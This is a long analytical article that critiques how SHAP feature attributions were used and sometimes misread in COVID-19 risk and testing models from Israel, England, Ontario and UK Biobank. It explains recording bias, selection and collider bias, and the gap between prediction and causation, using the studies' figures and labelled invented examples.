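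Research on ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, did not involve SHAP but shows how to handle an uncertain association. Griffith and colleagues describe data from a British symptom-tracking app in which people who took these drugs were twice as likely to report a COVID-19 infection, after adjustment for age, weight, diabetes and heart disease. In an earlier version of the data, the odds ratio was above four. Among users who had been tested, the drugs seemed mildly protective. The app's researchers calculated that selection bias could explain the association, and other teams planned clinical trials. Guidelines continued to recommend the drugs in the meantime.

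## How was SHAP used in models built for screening and triage?

Two Israeli teams used SHAP on models for people outside hospital, where doctors and officials had to decide whom to warn, whom to test and whom to treat at home. One model, from Clalit, estimated the risk of dying if infected, and the other estimated the chance of a positive test. Both teams trained gradient-boosted trees with LightGBM and published a beeswarm plot. To interpret the plots correctly, readers need to know which model Clalit's plot explains and how the symptoms got into the testing model's data.

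### Clalit's model before and after recalibration

Barda and colleagues trained their baseline model on 1,050,000 randomly chosen members over age 10. They used data from the year before June 2018 to predict who would need hospital care for pneumonia, influenza, another respiratory infection or sepsis in the following year. This happened to 11,718 people, or 1.1%. The baseline model had an AUROC of 0.820 on members held out for testing.

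The team then recalibrated the predictions for COVID-19, using Chinese fatality rates by age group and sex, adjusted to Israel's population. An algorithm corrected the predictions one group at a time, for example women aged 60 to 69, until every group's average was within 1% of its target. The oldest groups needed the largest increases. The team had also planned to recalibrate for chronic diseases, but dropped the plan because it doubted the Chinese data. Clalit began using the result around mid-March 2020, just before Israel's first death from COVID-19.

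The SHAP plot explains only the baseline model, and the recalibration would have changed the plot. When two models are added together, their Shapley values add too. Suppose the correction added 2 to the log-odds of everyone aged 70 or over, who make up 15% of members. Marginal SHAP would attribute all of this to age. Age's SHAP value would rise by 1.7 for older members and fall by 0.3 for everyone else, while the values for blood tests and diagnoses stayed the same. The real correction was more complicated and also depended on sex, but a plot of the deployed predictor would almost certainly give age more weight than the published one does.

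By July 2020 the team could test the deployed predictor on 4,179 patients diagnosed up to mid-April, of whom 143 died. Its AUROC was 0.943. The rise from 0.820 doesn't show how much recalibration helped, because the two figures are for different outcomes in different people. Age accounts for most of the higher figure. The article lists deaths by ten-year age group, and ranking the patients by age group alone gives an AUROC of about 0.93.

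The team compared the predictor with the risk criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which flagged 40% of the patients and included 98% of those who died. At a 5% risk threshold, the predictor flagged 15% of the patients and included 88% of the deaths. By the article's figures, flagging everyone aged 70 or over would have covered 13% of the patients and 82% of the deaths. The predictor is probably better than age alone, but not by much. A reader who took the 24 rows of the SHAP plot as an explanation of who dies of COVID-19 would therefore overestimate the role of the 23 besides age.

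Clalit also used the predictor to help decide who got tested first. Members with a predicted risk of 5% to 10% received a text message and, if they caught COVID-19 and stayed at home, more frequent check-ups. Barda and colleagues don't describe giving SHAP values to doctors or members for any of these decisions. Clalit was already using the predictor when the 4,179 patients fell ill, so if the extra care saved lives, the validation understates the risk flagged patients would have faced without it.

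### How clinicians chose the 24 features

To choose among about 15,000 candidate features in Clalit's records, the team trained a first model on a separate group of a million members and ranked the features by information gain, a measure of how much splitting on a feature improves the trees. Clinicians reviewed the top 30 and kept those that made medical sense. The team then added conditions that early reports had linked to severe COVID-19, for a total of 24 features.

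This made the model easier to understand and to share with other health organisations, but it also limits what the SHAP plot can prove. The rows are plausible partly because clinicians had removed the ones that weren't, so a doctor reading the plot may overestimate how much sound medicine the algorithm discovered by itself.

Barda and colleagues note that researchers later linked several of the model's blood tests to severe COVID-19, including lymphocytes, C-reactive protein and albumin. They take this to support their view that the baseline model captures "a physiologic tendency" to severe infection. The overlap is weak evidence, because the same tests are abnormal in people with many different illnesses. The claim about physiology is the only one in the article that goes beyond the model. Elsewhere, the article describes only how features raised or lowered the prediction.

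### When a missing blood test has a SHAP value

Many members had no recent result for some of the blood tests. Among the 4,179 COVID-19 patients, 95.5% had no chloride result, 84% had no C-reactive protein and 58% had no albumin. LightGBM doesn't need these gaps filled. At each split, it sends people without a result down whichever branch fits the training data better. A missing result therefore gets a SHAP value just as any other value of the feature does, and the Clalit plot shows it as a grey dot.

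Suppose a tree adds 1 to the log-odds of anyone with a chloride result, whatever the level, and nothing for people without one. If 5% of members have a result, marginal SHAP gives them +0.95 and everyone else −0.05. A member with normal chloride then gets a large positive attribution just for having been tested, because doctors rarely measure chloride in healthy people.

If a doctor ordered a chloride test for a healthy member, the predicted risk could change although the member's health had not. In a hospital that measured chloride in everyone, having a result would no longer help predict risk. For this reason, Barda and colleagues warn other organisations that use the model not to fill in missing results. They also used patient data from before February 2020, so that the pandemic's effect on routine care could not influence the predictions.

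The plot was useful because its grey dots let a reader see that the model partly relies on doctors' decisions about whom to test. A ranking of features would have shown that chloride mattered to the model, but not that a missing chloride measurement did.

### From SHAP values to odds ratios

Barda and colleagues converted the SHAP values for age, albumin and the percentage of lymphocytes to odds ratios. This is possible because adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds. A SHAP value of 0.7 means the feature multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or about 2.

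In epidemiology, an odds ratio usually compares people who have a risk factor with people who don't. The SHAP version compares a person with the average prediction, so the line at 1 in these plots marks the average member. For the older man with diabetes in the invented model of severe COVID-19, the SHAP value of diabetes gives an odds ratio of 4.2, while comparing him with himself without diabetes gives 7.4.

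Because two people of the same age can have different ratios, the plots show a smoothed line through the values of 10,000 people. Doctors will find odds ratios more familiar than SHAP values, but they may mistake these ratios for the adjusted odds ratios they know from medical journals.

### Why a headache seemed to prove infection

The testing model by Zoabi and colleagues had eight yes-or-no features, including five symptoms. The SHAP plot explains the same model that the article evaluates, so it passes the first check. The problem is in the data and is easy to see from the article's counts.

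| Recorded feature | Tested negative (of 90,839) | Tested positive (of 8,393) | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 68 | 1,731 | 96.2% |
| Sore throat | 96 | 1,177 | 92.5% |
| Shortness of breath | 71 | 859 | 92.4% |
| Known contact | 1,455 | 4,052 | 73.6% |
| Fever | 4,387 | 3,735 | 46.0% |
| Cough | 10,715 | 4,053 | 27.4% |

Among the people who tested negative, 10,715 had a cough recorded and only 68 had a headache. Headaches are far too common for that count to be right. Zoabi and colleagues explain that the ministry's symptom records were more complete for people who tested positive, because epidemiological investigators followed up those cases. For everyone else, "no" could mean that nobody had reported the symptom. An unreported symptom therefore looked the same as an absent one, whereas Clalit's data showed when a blood test was missing.

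SHAP reports this pattern correctly. A model with headache as its only feature, fitted exactly to these counts, gives a SHAP value of +5.7 to people with a recorded headache and −0.1 to the rest. The same calculation for cough gives +1.7 and −0.3. In a beeswarm plot, headache would have a few dots very far to the right, as a rare but highly specific symptom would. SHAP can't distinguish the two cases because it uses only the model and its inputs, not information about when or why someone recorded them.

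If headache had been recorded for 10% of the people who tested negative, its SHAP value would drop from 5.7 to about 0.8. Only 16% of the people with a headache would then be infected, but the headache-only model would still give each of them a 96% risk. Something like this could happen at a testing station where staff asked everyone the same questions. The test on the following week's records could not reveal the problem, because the ministry had collected them in the same way.

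A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values would make the artefact harder to spot. Because so few people have a headache on record, the mean is 0.21 for headache and 0.49 for cough in these one-feature models. The beeswarm plot gives reason for suspicion, but only to a reader who already knows how common headaches are. *COVID-19 diagnosis prediction by symptoms of tested individuals* (Zoabi and Shomron, 2020) presented an earlier version of the model with the same AUROC and a SHAP ranking, and did not mention the recording bias.

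### The refit without three symptoms

Zoabi and colleagues deserve credit for reporting the problem in the final article and testing how much it mattered. They removed headache, sore throat and shortness of breath and retrained the model on the remaining five features. The AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.862, and they published a second SHAP plot for the new model. Few studies of the time let readers see how well a model did without its most suspect features.

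The refit doesn't remove all the bias. Zoabi and colleagues treat cough and fever as balanced because smaller shares of the people with those symptoms tested positive. Investigators who asked infected people about headaches probably asked about cough and fever too, so those symptoms may also be recorded more completely for positive cases. The true AUROC could be lower than 0.862.

A further test is less convincing. The researchers replaced 10% and then 20% of the "no" answers in the test data with blanks, and the model still did well. This simulates missing data, but the bias comes from real symptoms recorded as "no" among people who tested negative. Changing some of those answers to "yes" would have been a better test. They also assume that their large sample helped to overcome the bias, but a larger sample reduces random error without removing bias.

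### Was there really no referral bias?

Zoabi and colleagues used data from the whole country and not just hospital patients, which avoids one common problem. But the people tested were still a selected group, because nearly everyone had an official reason for the test, and fever and cough were among the reasons. Zoabi and colleagues instead argue that these official reasons meant there was "no apparent referral bias".

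Published accounts of the testing rules differ. According to *A nationwide analysis of population group differences in the COVID-19 epidemic*, early testing in Israel was only for people who had both symptoms and a link to a known case. *The impact of SARS-CoV-2 on respiratory syndromic and sentinel surveillance in Israel* describes symptoms, exposure, foreign travel and membership of a high-risk group as alternative grounds. The records fit the looser rules better. At least 67% of the people tested had none of the five symptoms and no known contact on record, a minimum that assumes nobody had more than one of these six features. Some had other reasons for a test, and others probably had unrecorded symptoms.

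An invented example shows how selecting people for testing can distort a model. Of 10,000 people, 1,000 have had contact with a case, and 20% of them are infected, compared with 2% of the others. Half of infected people cough, and so do 5% of uninfected people. Officials test everyone with a cough or a known contact. In the whole population, 28% of people with a cough are infected, compared with 2% of those without one. Among the people tested, the figures are 28% and 12%, because anyone tested without a cough is a contact. A model trained on the tested people would give cough much less weight than one trained on the whole population, and would greatly overestimate the risk of people without a cough.

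Testing is a collider here, and the bias it introduces for cough is in the opposite direction to the recording bias for headache. The SHAP values combine both biases, which nobody can separate by looking at the plot.

The article nevertheless recommends the model for screening "the general population" worldwide. That fails the fifth check, because the model was trained and evaluated only on people who qualified for a test. Shmueli, Mansuri and colleagues (2021) were more cautious in *A multi-layer model for the early detection of COVID-19*. They used 264,516 tests of members of Maccabi, another Israeli health organisation, and warned against extending their findings to people who had not been tested.

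Their results also suggest that symptoms are less informative than the ministry's data imply. Their model had an AUROC of about 0.71 when it used only what people reported around the time of the test, including symptoms and exposure. Loss of taste or smell was the most telling symptom, but even in the age group where it was most informative, only 33% of people who reported it tested positive. The Maccabi data run to October 2020, so part of the gap may come from changes in testing and the epidemic. But staff collected this information before anyone knew the test result, which prevents the kind of bias that affected reports of headache.

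### Does the plot support social distancing?

Known contact with an infected person was among the most important features in the SHAP plot. Zoabi and colleagues write that this confirms how easily the virus spreads and highlights "the importance of social distancing". Tripath (2021) draws the same conclusion from the same data in *Early Diagnostic Prediction of Covid-19 using Gradient-Boosting Machine Model*.

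The plot is hardly evidence for distancing, though distancing was probably sensible. The data don't record who kept their distance, so the model could not compare people who did with people who didn't. The SHAP value of contact also depends on the testing rules. In the ministry's records, 74% of people with a known contact tested positive, compared with 18% of household contacts and 11% of other contacts in the Maccabi data. By June 2020, Israel was offering tests to contacts without symptoms, which would lower the share of positive results even if the virus spread just as easily. A change in policy could therefore shrink the SHAP value, and the same reasoning would then make distancing seem less important.

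### Calculation and correlation

Both articles are weak on the second and third checks. Neither main text names the value function or the background data. Barda and colleagues' odds ratios imply that their SHAP values are in log-odds, but Zoabi and colleagues give no scale. Zoabi and colleagues also describe SHAP as comparing "models with subsets of the feature space", which could suggest that they retrained the model for every subset, although SHAP software keeps the same model and changes its inputs.

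Neither team reports how strongly its features were correlated. Clalit's features include both the number of earlier hospital stays and their total length. These two must be correlated, so SHAP may split the credit between them arbitrarily.

*Integrating Interpretability in Machine Learning and Deep Neural Networks* (Khoury, Zoabi and colleagues, 2024), co-written by two of the testing model's developers, reports no correlation above 0.7 between the eight features and concludes that correlation was unlikely to distort the importance scores. This threshold is almost impossible to reach for rare yes-or-no features. Only about 2% of people had a headache on record and about 15% had a cough, so even if everyone with a headache had also had a cough, the correlation would be only 0.33.

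### What later researchers did with the symptom data

Khoury and colleagues trained a new boosted-tree model and a neural network on the same two weeks of ministry records. They applied nine methods for measuring feature importance, including SHAP, and counted how often each feature ranked in the top four. Sore throat did so in seven of the nine, more than any other feature. They also fitted a logistic regression, which gave consistent results.

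The 2021 article had named sore throat as one of the three symptoms with biased reporting. Khoury and colleagues note that the accuracy of its reporting needs investigation, but they still interpret sore throat as a sign of a weak immune response and suggest that people who have one may need booster vaccinations. They also draw on other studies and on data about symptoms after vaccination, but the agreement between the nine methods adds very little support. All nine explain models trained on the same records, so they would reproduce the same recording bias.

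Tripath also repeated the analysis, including the 96.2% figure for headache, and still concluded that the method could provide "an unbiased detection of covid-19".

Yousef, Showe and Ben Shlomo (2021) made the same mistake without using SHAP. In *Clinical presentation of COVID-19*, they trained a random forest on the ministry's records and turned the results into a checklist for triage staff. The checklist rates the likelihood of infection for anyone with a sore throat or shortness of breath as "absolute". Before training, the researchers had deleted every positive case without a recorded symptom, assuming most were errors, which made symptoms look even more decisive. The refit by Zoabi and colleagues was considerably better.

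*A framework for optimizing COVID-19 testing policy* (Grushka-Cohen, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) used the same data source to address a more practical question, which was how many infected people a model would find if officials could test only those it ranked highest. A support vector machine found 67% of each week's positive cases among its top 5,000 people. A rule that gave two points for a known contact and one each for cough and fever found 69%. With only 1,000 tests available, the model found 34% and the rule 27%. When such a simple rule performs nearly as well as the model, staff can use the rule and see the reason for every decision without SHAP.

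The researchers also trained one model on the first wave and another on later weeks, and tested both on the same later period. The newer model found more cases when tests were scarce, and the older one found more when they were plentiful. The researchers attribute the difference to changes in testing policy, although the epidemic itself had also changed. They recommend keeping part of the testing capacity for randomly chosen people. Iceland did this, and 13.3% of its targeted tests were positive, compared with 0.6% in the random sample. Data from random testing would also remove the selection problem from any SHAP analysis, if staff recorded symptoms before the result was known.

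*Risk Stratification Model for Severe COVID-19 Disease* points out that Clalit's predictor dates from a time before vaccines, when more virulent variants were dominant. Barda and colleagues designed the predictor so that anyone could recalibrate it when new fatality rates became available. Recalibrating it would change the predicted COVID-19 risks but not the published SHAP plot, because the plot explains a model of respiratory infections in 2018 and 2019.

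## Were SHAP values misread as risk factors in studies of patients?

The two Israeli teams built models to decide whom to test or warn. Other researchers trained similar models mainly to learn from the SHAP values which patients were at risk and why. The explanation is the main result of these studies, so misreading it matters more.

Three of the studies used large sets of individual records. *Contrasting factors associated with COVID-19-related ICU admission and death outcomes* (Cavallaro, Moiz and colleagues, 2021) covered 13,954 hospital patients in England diagnosed by 28 June 2020, of whom 5,007 died. *Insights Into Co-Morbidity and Other Risk Factors Related to COVID-19 Within Ontario* (Snider, Patel and McBean, 2021) covered 57,390 people in Ontario who had tested positive, of whom 2,822 died. *Uncovering Clinical Risk Factors and Predicting Severe COVID-19 Cases* (Wong, Xiang and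 colleagues, 2021) used UK Biobank, where 7,846 volunteers had tested positive by December 2020. Of these, 2,386 had been in hospital when tested or had died of COVID-19 (477 deaths).

All three teams trained XGBoost models and compared them with logistic regression. The table gives the AUROCs. The Ontario comparison is in a companion article, *Identification of Variable Importance for Predictions of Mortality From COVID-19* (Snider, McBean and colleagues, 2021).

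| Study | Outcome | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavallaro and colleagues | Death, hospital patients | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| | Intensive care, hospital patients | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Snider and colleagues | Death, people who tested positive | 0.956 | 0.952 |
| Wong and colleagues | Severe illness, infected volunteers | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| | Death, infected volunteers | 0.814 | 0.810 |
| | Severe illness, all volunteers | 0.696 | 0.712 |
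| | Death, all volunteers | 0.825 | 0.833 |

The Ontario model isn't necessarily the best of these. Its patients were aged 0 to 105, and a model can get a high AUROC largely by ranking older patients above younger ones. Wong and colleagues illustrate this with QCOVID, a British model whose C index for death was 0.928 overall but only 0.62 to 0.87 within age bands.

Except for intensive care, logistic regression's AUROC was within 0.02 of XGBoost's or higher. Logistic regression also gives a confidence interval for each coefficient, which an ordinary SHAP chart doesn't. Its coefficients aren't causal effects either, and treating them as such is the Table 2 fallacy. But these small differences in AUROC mean the curves and interactions in the SHAP charts, which all three teams emphasised, added little to the predictions.

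### Intensive-care admission is partly a clinician's decision

Admission to intensive care depends on how ill patients are, whether clinicians expect it to help, whether the patient wants it and whether a bed is free. In the English data, each additional ten years of age multiplied the odds of death by 1.56 but the odds of admission to intensive care by 0.76. A chronic neurological condition barely changed the odds of death (odds ratio 1.06) but cut the odds of admission to about a third (0.32). Heart disease, kidney disease and type 1 diabetes also lowered predicted admission, and their average SHAP values in the XGBoost model were negative.

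A reader who took admission to intensive care as a measure of severity would conclude that neurological disease protects people from severe COVID-19. Cavallaro and colleagues suggest instead that clinicians judged some older and chronically ill patients less able to benefit from it. Suppose 20% of patients under 60 and 40% of those over 80 become ill enough for intensive care, and clinicians admit 90% of the first group and 20% of the second. Then 18% of the younger patients and 8% of the older ones are admitted. An accurate model of admission will give old age a negative SHAP value, although the older patients are twice as likely to be critically ill.

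The SHAP curve for age fell abruptly at around 60, and the researchers think that clinicians may have applied an age threshold. This is plausible, but boosted trees predict in steps, so they can make a gradual decline look sudden. Plotting the actual admission rate for each year of age would be a simple way to check.

Obesity had the opposite pattern, with odds ratios of 3.37 for intensive care and 1.16 for death. Cavallaro and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have admitted obese patients more readily, or that intensive care may have been especially effective for them. The data include no measure of how ill patients were on arrival, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. It is reasonable to use such a model to review who gets into intensive care, but using it to triage new patients would repeat the decisions of spring 2020, whether or not they were right.

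The article's conclusion is less careful because it defines severe COVID-19 as death or transfer to intensive care, although the analysis had just shown how much the two outcomes differ.

Some of the predictive power may also come from how staff recorded data. About 13% of patients had no ethnicity on record. Compared with white British patients, they had 0.16 times the odds of intensive care but about the same odds of death. The average SHAP value of a missing ethnicity was −1.78 in the intensive-care model, among the largest in magnitude of any feature. Cavallaro and colleagues point out that staff may have recorded ethnicity more often once a patient reached intensive care. If so, the missing value is a consequence of the outcome, much like the unrecorded headaches in the Israeli testing data, and the AUROC of 0.83 partly depends on information recorded after the outcome.

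The researchers also warn that this could bias the comparisons between ethnic groups. Black Caribbean patients, for example, had an odds ratio of 5.2 for intensive care and 1.5 for death. If staff on ordinary wards left ethnicity blank more often for these patients than for white British patients, the odds ratio for intensive care is too high. Refitting the model without the incomplete records would not remove this bias, because the missing patients would still be mostly those who never reached intensive care.

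### Was asthma protective?

In the caption of a chart comparing the two outcomes, Cavallaro and colleagues call asthma a risk factor for intensive care "but protective for death". But the odds ratio for death was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.01), and the main text correctly lists asthma among the conditions with no significant association. Even a clear association would not mean that asthma protects patients, because hospital admission alone can make it look protective, as the earlier worked example showed.

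The SHAP chart makes the finding look firmer than it is. Almost all of the approximately 1,170 patients with asthma had a negative SHAP value for death, but these values all come from one model, so they aren't 1,170 separate pieces of evidence. If the model has learned to subtract 0.1 from the log-odds of everyone with asthma, all of those patients' dots will lie on the same side of zero. If it were trained on another sample of patients, it might learn to add 0.1 instead, and all the dots would move to the other side. The agreement between dots shows how uniformly the model treats asthma, so the confidence interval is needed to judge how certain the direction is.

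The chart can also hide a possible risk. Chinese patients had an odds ratio of 1.78 for death, with an interval from slightly below 1 to about 3.7, but their average SHAP value in the death model was 0.00. There were only about 40 Chinese patients, and a boosted-tree model with a penalty on complexity will usually ignore such a small group, so a SHAP value of zero may mean that there was too little data.

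### Do effects vary between patients?

Cavallaro and colleagues' strongest claim for SHAP is that it shows how the effect of a disease varies from patient to patient, which an odds ratio cannot. All patients with type 2 diabetes had positive SHAP values for death, but for intensive care some had positive values and others negative. They interpret this to mean that diabetes strengthened the case for admission in some patients and weakened it in others.

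A model gives two people with the same disease different SHAP values for it only if the model includes an interaction between the disease and other features, as the invented model of severe COVID-19 did with diabetes and age. That interaction may not exist in patients, because boosted trees also fit interactions that appear in the training data by chance.

For type 2 diabetes, the SHAP pattern could well be due to chance. The regression gave an odds ratio of 1.02 for intensive care, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.15. A mixture of positive and negative SHAP values around zero could mean that real effects in different patients cancel out, or that there is no effect and the trees fitted noise. The AUROC doesn't show which explanation is right. For death, XGBoost did no better than a regression without interactions. For intensive care it did slightly better, but the bend in the age curve alone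 could explain that.

Researchers can check this variation directly by adding an interaction between diabetes and age to the regression and reporting its confidence interval. They can also retrain XGBoost on resampled patients and see whether the same people keep their positive or negative SHAP values. Cavallaro and colleagues describe SHAP interaction values in their methods, and these would at least have identified the features behind the variation.

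They also take the clusters in the SHAP values of type 1 diabetes and of chronic liver, neurological and heart disease to suggest "different groups under the same labels". For kidney disease, they suggest that the wide spread may reflect the variety of conditions in that category. But the dataset records kidney disease only as yes or no, so two patients with identical records get identical SHAP values, even if one has mild disease and the other is on dialysis. The clusters can only reflect other recorded features, such as age or admission day. These may be related to the type of disease, but the chart doesn't show that they are. Also, only about 1.2% of the patients, or roughly 170 people, had type 1 diabetes.

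### A score that makes age look unimportant

Cavallaro and colleagues deserve credit for checking their SHAP results against regression, a more familiar method. They fitted a straight line through zero to each feature's SHAP values and used the slope as a score that could be compared with a regression coefficient. For a yes-or-no feature, the score is the average SHAP value of the people who have it. The ranking of features by this score agreed very well with the ranking by odds ratio for intensive care (a rank correlation of 0.97) but only moderately for death (0.47). They call the two methods "largely consistent", which is fair for intensive care but generous for death.

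Part of the disagreement comes from the score itself. Age scores 0.02 for death, lower than heart disease at 0.05, although heart disease had an odds ratio of only 1.02. In the regression, the odds of death triple between ages 56 and 81, the range covering the middle half of patients. The score doesn't reflect this because a line through zero has to start at age 0, while SHAP values are measured from the average patient. With a slope of 0.445 per ten years, a mean age of about 68 and a standard deviation of about 18 years, the formula gives 0.03. Ranking risk factors by the published score would put age, the strongest, near the bottom.

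The collinearity check was sound but limited. All the variance inflation factors were below 1.3, so no feature was close to being a linear combination of the others. This does not settle how SHAP divides credit among the features, but with values this low, the division is less of a concern than in a model with many blood tests. The researchers also report that their SHAP values are in log-odds and come from TreeSHAP, but they don't say which version of TreeSHAP they used.

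Cavallaro and colleagues validated their models only on a random tenth of the same patients, and only by AUROC. They describe all the models as having "excellent performances", which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.68 for death.

### A falling curve in Ontario

The date of the positive test was the most important feature in the Ontario model apart from age. People who tested positive around April 2020 had raised SHAP values, and those who tested positive in September and October had much lower ones. Snider and colleagues conclude that better treatment is the more likely explanation. In the companion article, they call it "very likely" and mention remdesivir, dexamethasone and hydroxychloroquine, although randomised trials had found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine in hospital patients.

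Treatment improved in 2020, which probably explains some of the fall. But the model has no feature for treatment, so the curve shows only that something associated with the date changed. Cavallaro and colleagues also found that later admission was associated with fewer deaths. They suggested that changing pressure on hospitals, growing expertise and differences in follow-up time might together explain this, and used admission day mainly to adjust for such changes.

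Wider testing is a strong rival explanation. Suppose 10,000 people catch the virus in spring and another 10,000 in autumn, and 100 die each time. In spring, laboratories test mainly the very ill and find 2,000 of the infections, including all the fatal ones. In autumn they test more widely and find 5,000, again including all the fatal ones. The death rate among known cases falls from 5% to 2%, although the disease is just as deadly. A model with season as its only feature would give spring a SHAP value of +0.68 and autumn −0.27. The Ontario model included age and chronic diseases, but nothing about symptoms or how ill people were when tested, so it could not correct for this.

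Snider and colleagues considered the objection and replied that test positivity, the share of tests that are positive, rose between October and December while mortality fell. They reason that positivity should not have risen if laboratories had simply been finding milder cases. But the model's data end on 20 October, before most of the period they cite. The curve also falls from April to October, so the relevant comparison is between spring and autumn.

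That comparison suggests the opposite. *Clinical risk, sociodemographic factors, and SARS-CoV-2 infection over time in Ontario, Canada* (Udell, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2022) covers adults living outside care homes. About 10% of the 17,719 people tested in the week of 29 March 2020 were positive, compared with 0.9% of the 69,107 tested in the week of 7 June. Positivity rose again in autumn, but on 20 October it was 3.42%, about a third of the level in early April, according to CP24's *Ontario reports 821 new COVID-19 cases, positivity climbs above 3 per cent* (2020). Global News found that Ontario ran about four and a half times as many tests in a week in October as in one in April, but recorded 13% more cases. *Comparison of longitudinal trends in self-reported symptoms and COVID-19 case activity* (Maharaj, Parker and colleagues, 2022) notes that restrictive testing is thought to have caused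 a considerable undercount in the first wave.

Shorter follow-up is a weaker explanation, if the data are as described. Snider and colleagues write that the survivors had recovered or were still in hospital on 1 January 2021, which allows at least ten weeks of follow-up after the last test. Shorter follow-up would have had a large effect if outcomes had been recorded only until the last test in October. Public Health Ontario's *COVID-19 in Ontario* (2020) lists only 14 deaths among the 5,266 cases reported from 11 to 17 October, compared with 3,062 among all 64,778 cases reported by then, and warns that the latest figures lag.

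The date is also related to who was falling ill. People aged 80 or over made up 11% of all cases up to mid-October but only 4% of those in the final week. SHAP therefore has to divide credit between age, care-home residence and date, and Snider and colleagues report no check of how these correlate. *COVID-19 excess mortality among long-term care residents in Ontario, Canada* found that mortality among residents who had tested positive fell from June to September and rose again from October to December. Those crude rates partly follow the waves of infection, but they don't fit well with the idea that treatment kept improving.

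### Care-home residents coded as zero

The Ontario data had no neighbourhood information for care-home residents. For everyone else, median income, ethnic concentration, commuting and household size were quintiles from 1 to 5, based on areas of about three city blocks. Snider and colleagues gave all 5,179 care-home residents a zero on these four features.

A decision tree treats zero as a number below 1, so a split between 0 and 1 on income separates care-home residents from everyone else, just as the model's care-home feature does. Five columns now contain the same information, and the trees may use any of them. This information matters because Public Health Ontario counted 1,981 deaths among 6,435 infected residents (31%), compared with about 2% among all other cases.

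Suppose the model adds 1 to the log-odds of people recorded as care-home residents and another 1 for people with a zero for neighbourhood income. Residents are 9% of the cases, and they are the only people with a zero for income. SHAP then gives each resident +0.91 for income and everyone else −0.09, a mean absolute value of 0.16. A beeswarm plot would show the lowest incomes with the highest risk, even though differences between real neighbourhood incomes have no effect on this model's predictions.

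For ethnic concentration, the distortion would run opposite to the finding, because care-home residents would look like people from the least diverse areas with a very high risk of death. Snider and colleagues left these residents, and so the misleading zeros, out of their income chart, but they mention no such step for the ethnicity chart. The overall ranking also includes care-home residents, so income may rank too high. They could have avoided the problem by training a separate model for people outside care homes.

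The article concludes that "people of lower income" face a higher risk. That may well be true, but the feature describes the neighbourhood and not the person.

### From prediction to vaccination schedules

Snider and colleagues claim that their models provide "specifics on the causative/impactful inter-relationships", and that these can be very valuable for designing public health measures and vaccination schedules. Nothing in the study supports the word "causative". It does not discuss confounders, and the features range from age to whether someone's neighbours commute.

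The two proposed uses need different evidence. A health ministry can use a good prediction to decide whom to vaccinate first without knowing why some people are at high risk. But this model predicts death among people who have already tested positive, so the ministry would also need to know who is likely to be infected. To design other measures, it would need to know what would change if the government intervened, and SHAP values from these records can't show that.

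The researchers also read individual values as if they were regression coefficients, writing that being male adds 0.25 to the log-odds. But SHAP values are relative to the average case, and 47% of the cases were men. If the model treats sex the same way in everyone, women must have a value of about −0.22, so the gap between men and women is 0.47. That gap corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.6, whereas 0.25 corresponds to about 1.3, so the misreading understates the model's estimate of the difference between the sexes.

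The validation has gaps too. The team tested the model on a random fifth of cases from the same eight months, which can't show how it would perform in a later wave. For any date after October 2020, the trees would keep applying the low risk they had learned for the latest cases. At a threshold of 50%, the model predicted 414 deaths in the test data, and 211 of those patients (51%) died. Snider and colleagues give 49%, which is the share of the 414 who survived. The model missed 353 of the 564 people who died. It classified 10,921 of the 11,477 people correctly, only eight more than if it had predicted that everyone would survive. A lower threshold would find more of the deaths, and the AUROC shows that the model ranks patients well, but these figures don't support calling the prediction "a strong indicator on whether a COVID-19 patient will die".

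A later article on Ontario, *Use of AI to assess COVID-19 variant impacts*, describes the same findings more cautiously, saying that patients from low-income and ethnically concentrated areas were more likely to be associated with death.

### Testosterone and kidney function in UK Biobank

The UK Biobank study has the best design of the three for learning about causes. The volunteers gave blood and answered questions between 2006 and 2010, so COVID-19 could not have altered their results. Wong and colleagues explain that this rules out reverse causality, a constant problem with blood tests taken in hospital. They used 97 features in four analyses, predicting severe illness or death among infected volunteers and among all volunteers. They tuned and tested the models on separate data, and reported calibration as well as the AUROC.

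Age had the largest mean absolute SHAP value in three of the four analyses. The number of medicines a person took, waist measurements, neighbourhood deprivation and cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, also ranked high. In the model of severe illness among all volunteers, waist-to-hip ratio ranked first and risk was lowest at ages 65 to 70. Wong and colleagues suggest that younger people may have been exposed to the virus more often through work and social life, which illustrates why a feature's role depends on the comparison group.

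The outcome also reflects hospital practice. "Severe" includes everyone who was in hospital when the swab was taken, and hospitals tested some inpatients as a precaution. A person admitted for heart failure who also had a mild infection would count as a severe case. Part of the SHAP value for taking many medicines may therefore reflect that people who take them are often in hospital. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that some patients had mild illness and that reasons for admission varied.

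Testosterone ranked second for death among infected volunteers. Wong and colleagues note that this may partly reflect men's higher risk, but say the hormone's own role needs study because the model "chose this variable instead of sex". That choice is weak evidence of a separate role, because testosterone nearly determines sex in this age group and gives the trees many more places to split than a yes-or-no feature does. In the team's simplified models, which had 27 features and no blood tests, being male rose to fourth place for death in both analyses. This supports the reading that testosterone was standing in for sex. An effect of the hormone itself should appear in the models fitted separately for each sex, but the researchers do not name testosterone among the leading features in their summary of those models.

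The simplified models did about as well as the full ones, so cystatin C added almost nothing to the predictions. Wong and colleagues reply, correctly, that the AUROC is insensitive to new features, and that even established risk factors for heart disease often raise it by only 0.01. They then suggest that the high SHAP ranking of cystatin C may point to kidney impairment as a mechanism. But cystatin C could also rank highly because it shares information with age, diabetes and obesity, and the model uses it in their place. Wong and colleagues consider XGBoost well suited to correlated features because each tree tends to use only one of a pair. This helps prediction, but it also makes the SHAP ranking partly arbitrary.

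The same caution applies to their finding that waist measurements predicted severity better than body mass index. The model included all of these measurements, so each one's SHAP value depended on the others. Fitting a separate model with each measurement alone would be a fairer comparison.

Wong and colleagues also used SHAP values to group the 477 people who died, and found three clusters. People in one were younger and more obese, and people in another were older and had more diabetes. They suggest that fatal infection may have biologically distinct types. Selecting only people who died could produce this pattern by itself through collider bias, since a younger person who dies is more likely to have had some other strong risk factor.

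### How the three teams worded their claims

Wong and colleagues are the only team to state plainly that their study cannot confirm causality, because of unknown confounders, and they ask for replication in other groups. But their wording is inconsistent. They hoped to find "potential causal risk factors", and they write that higher levels of several features "generally lead to" more severe illness. A reader who skips the limitations could easily mistake these features for causes.

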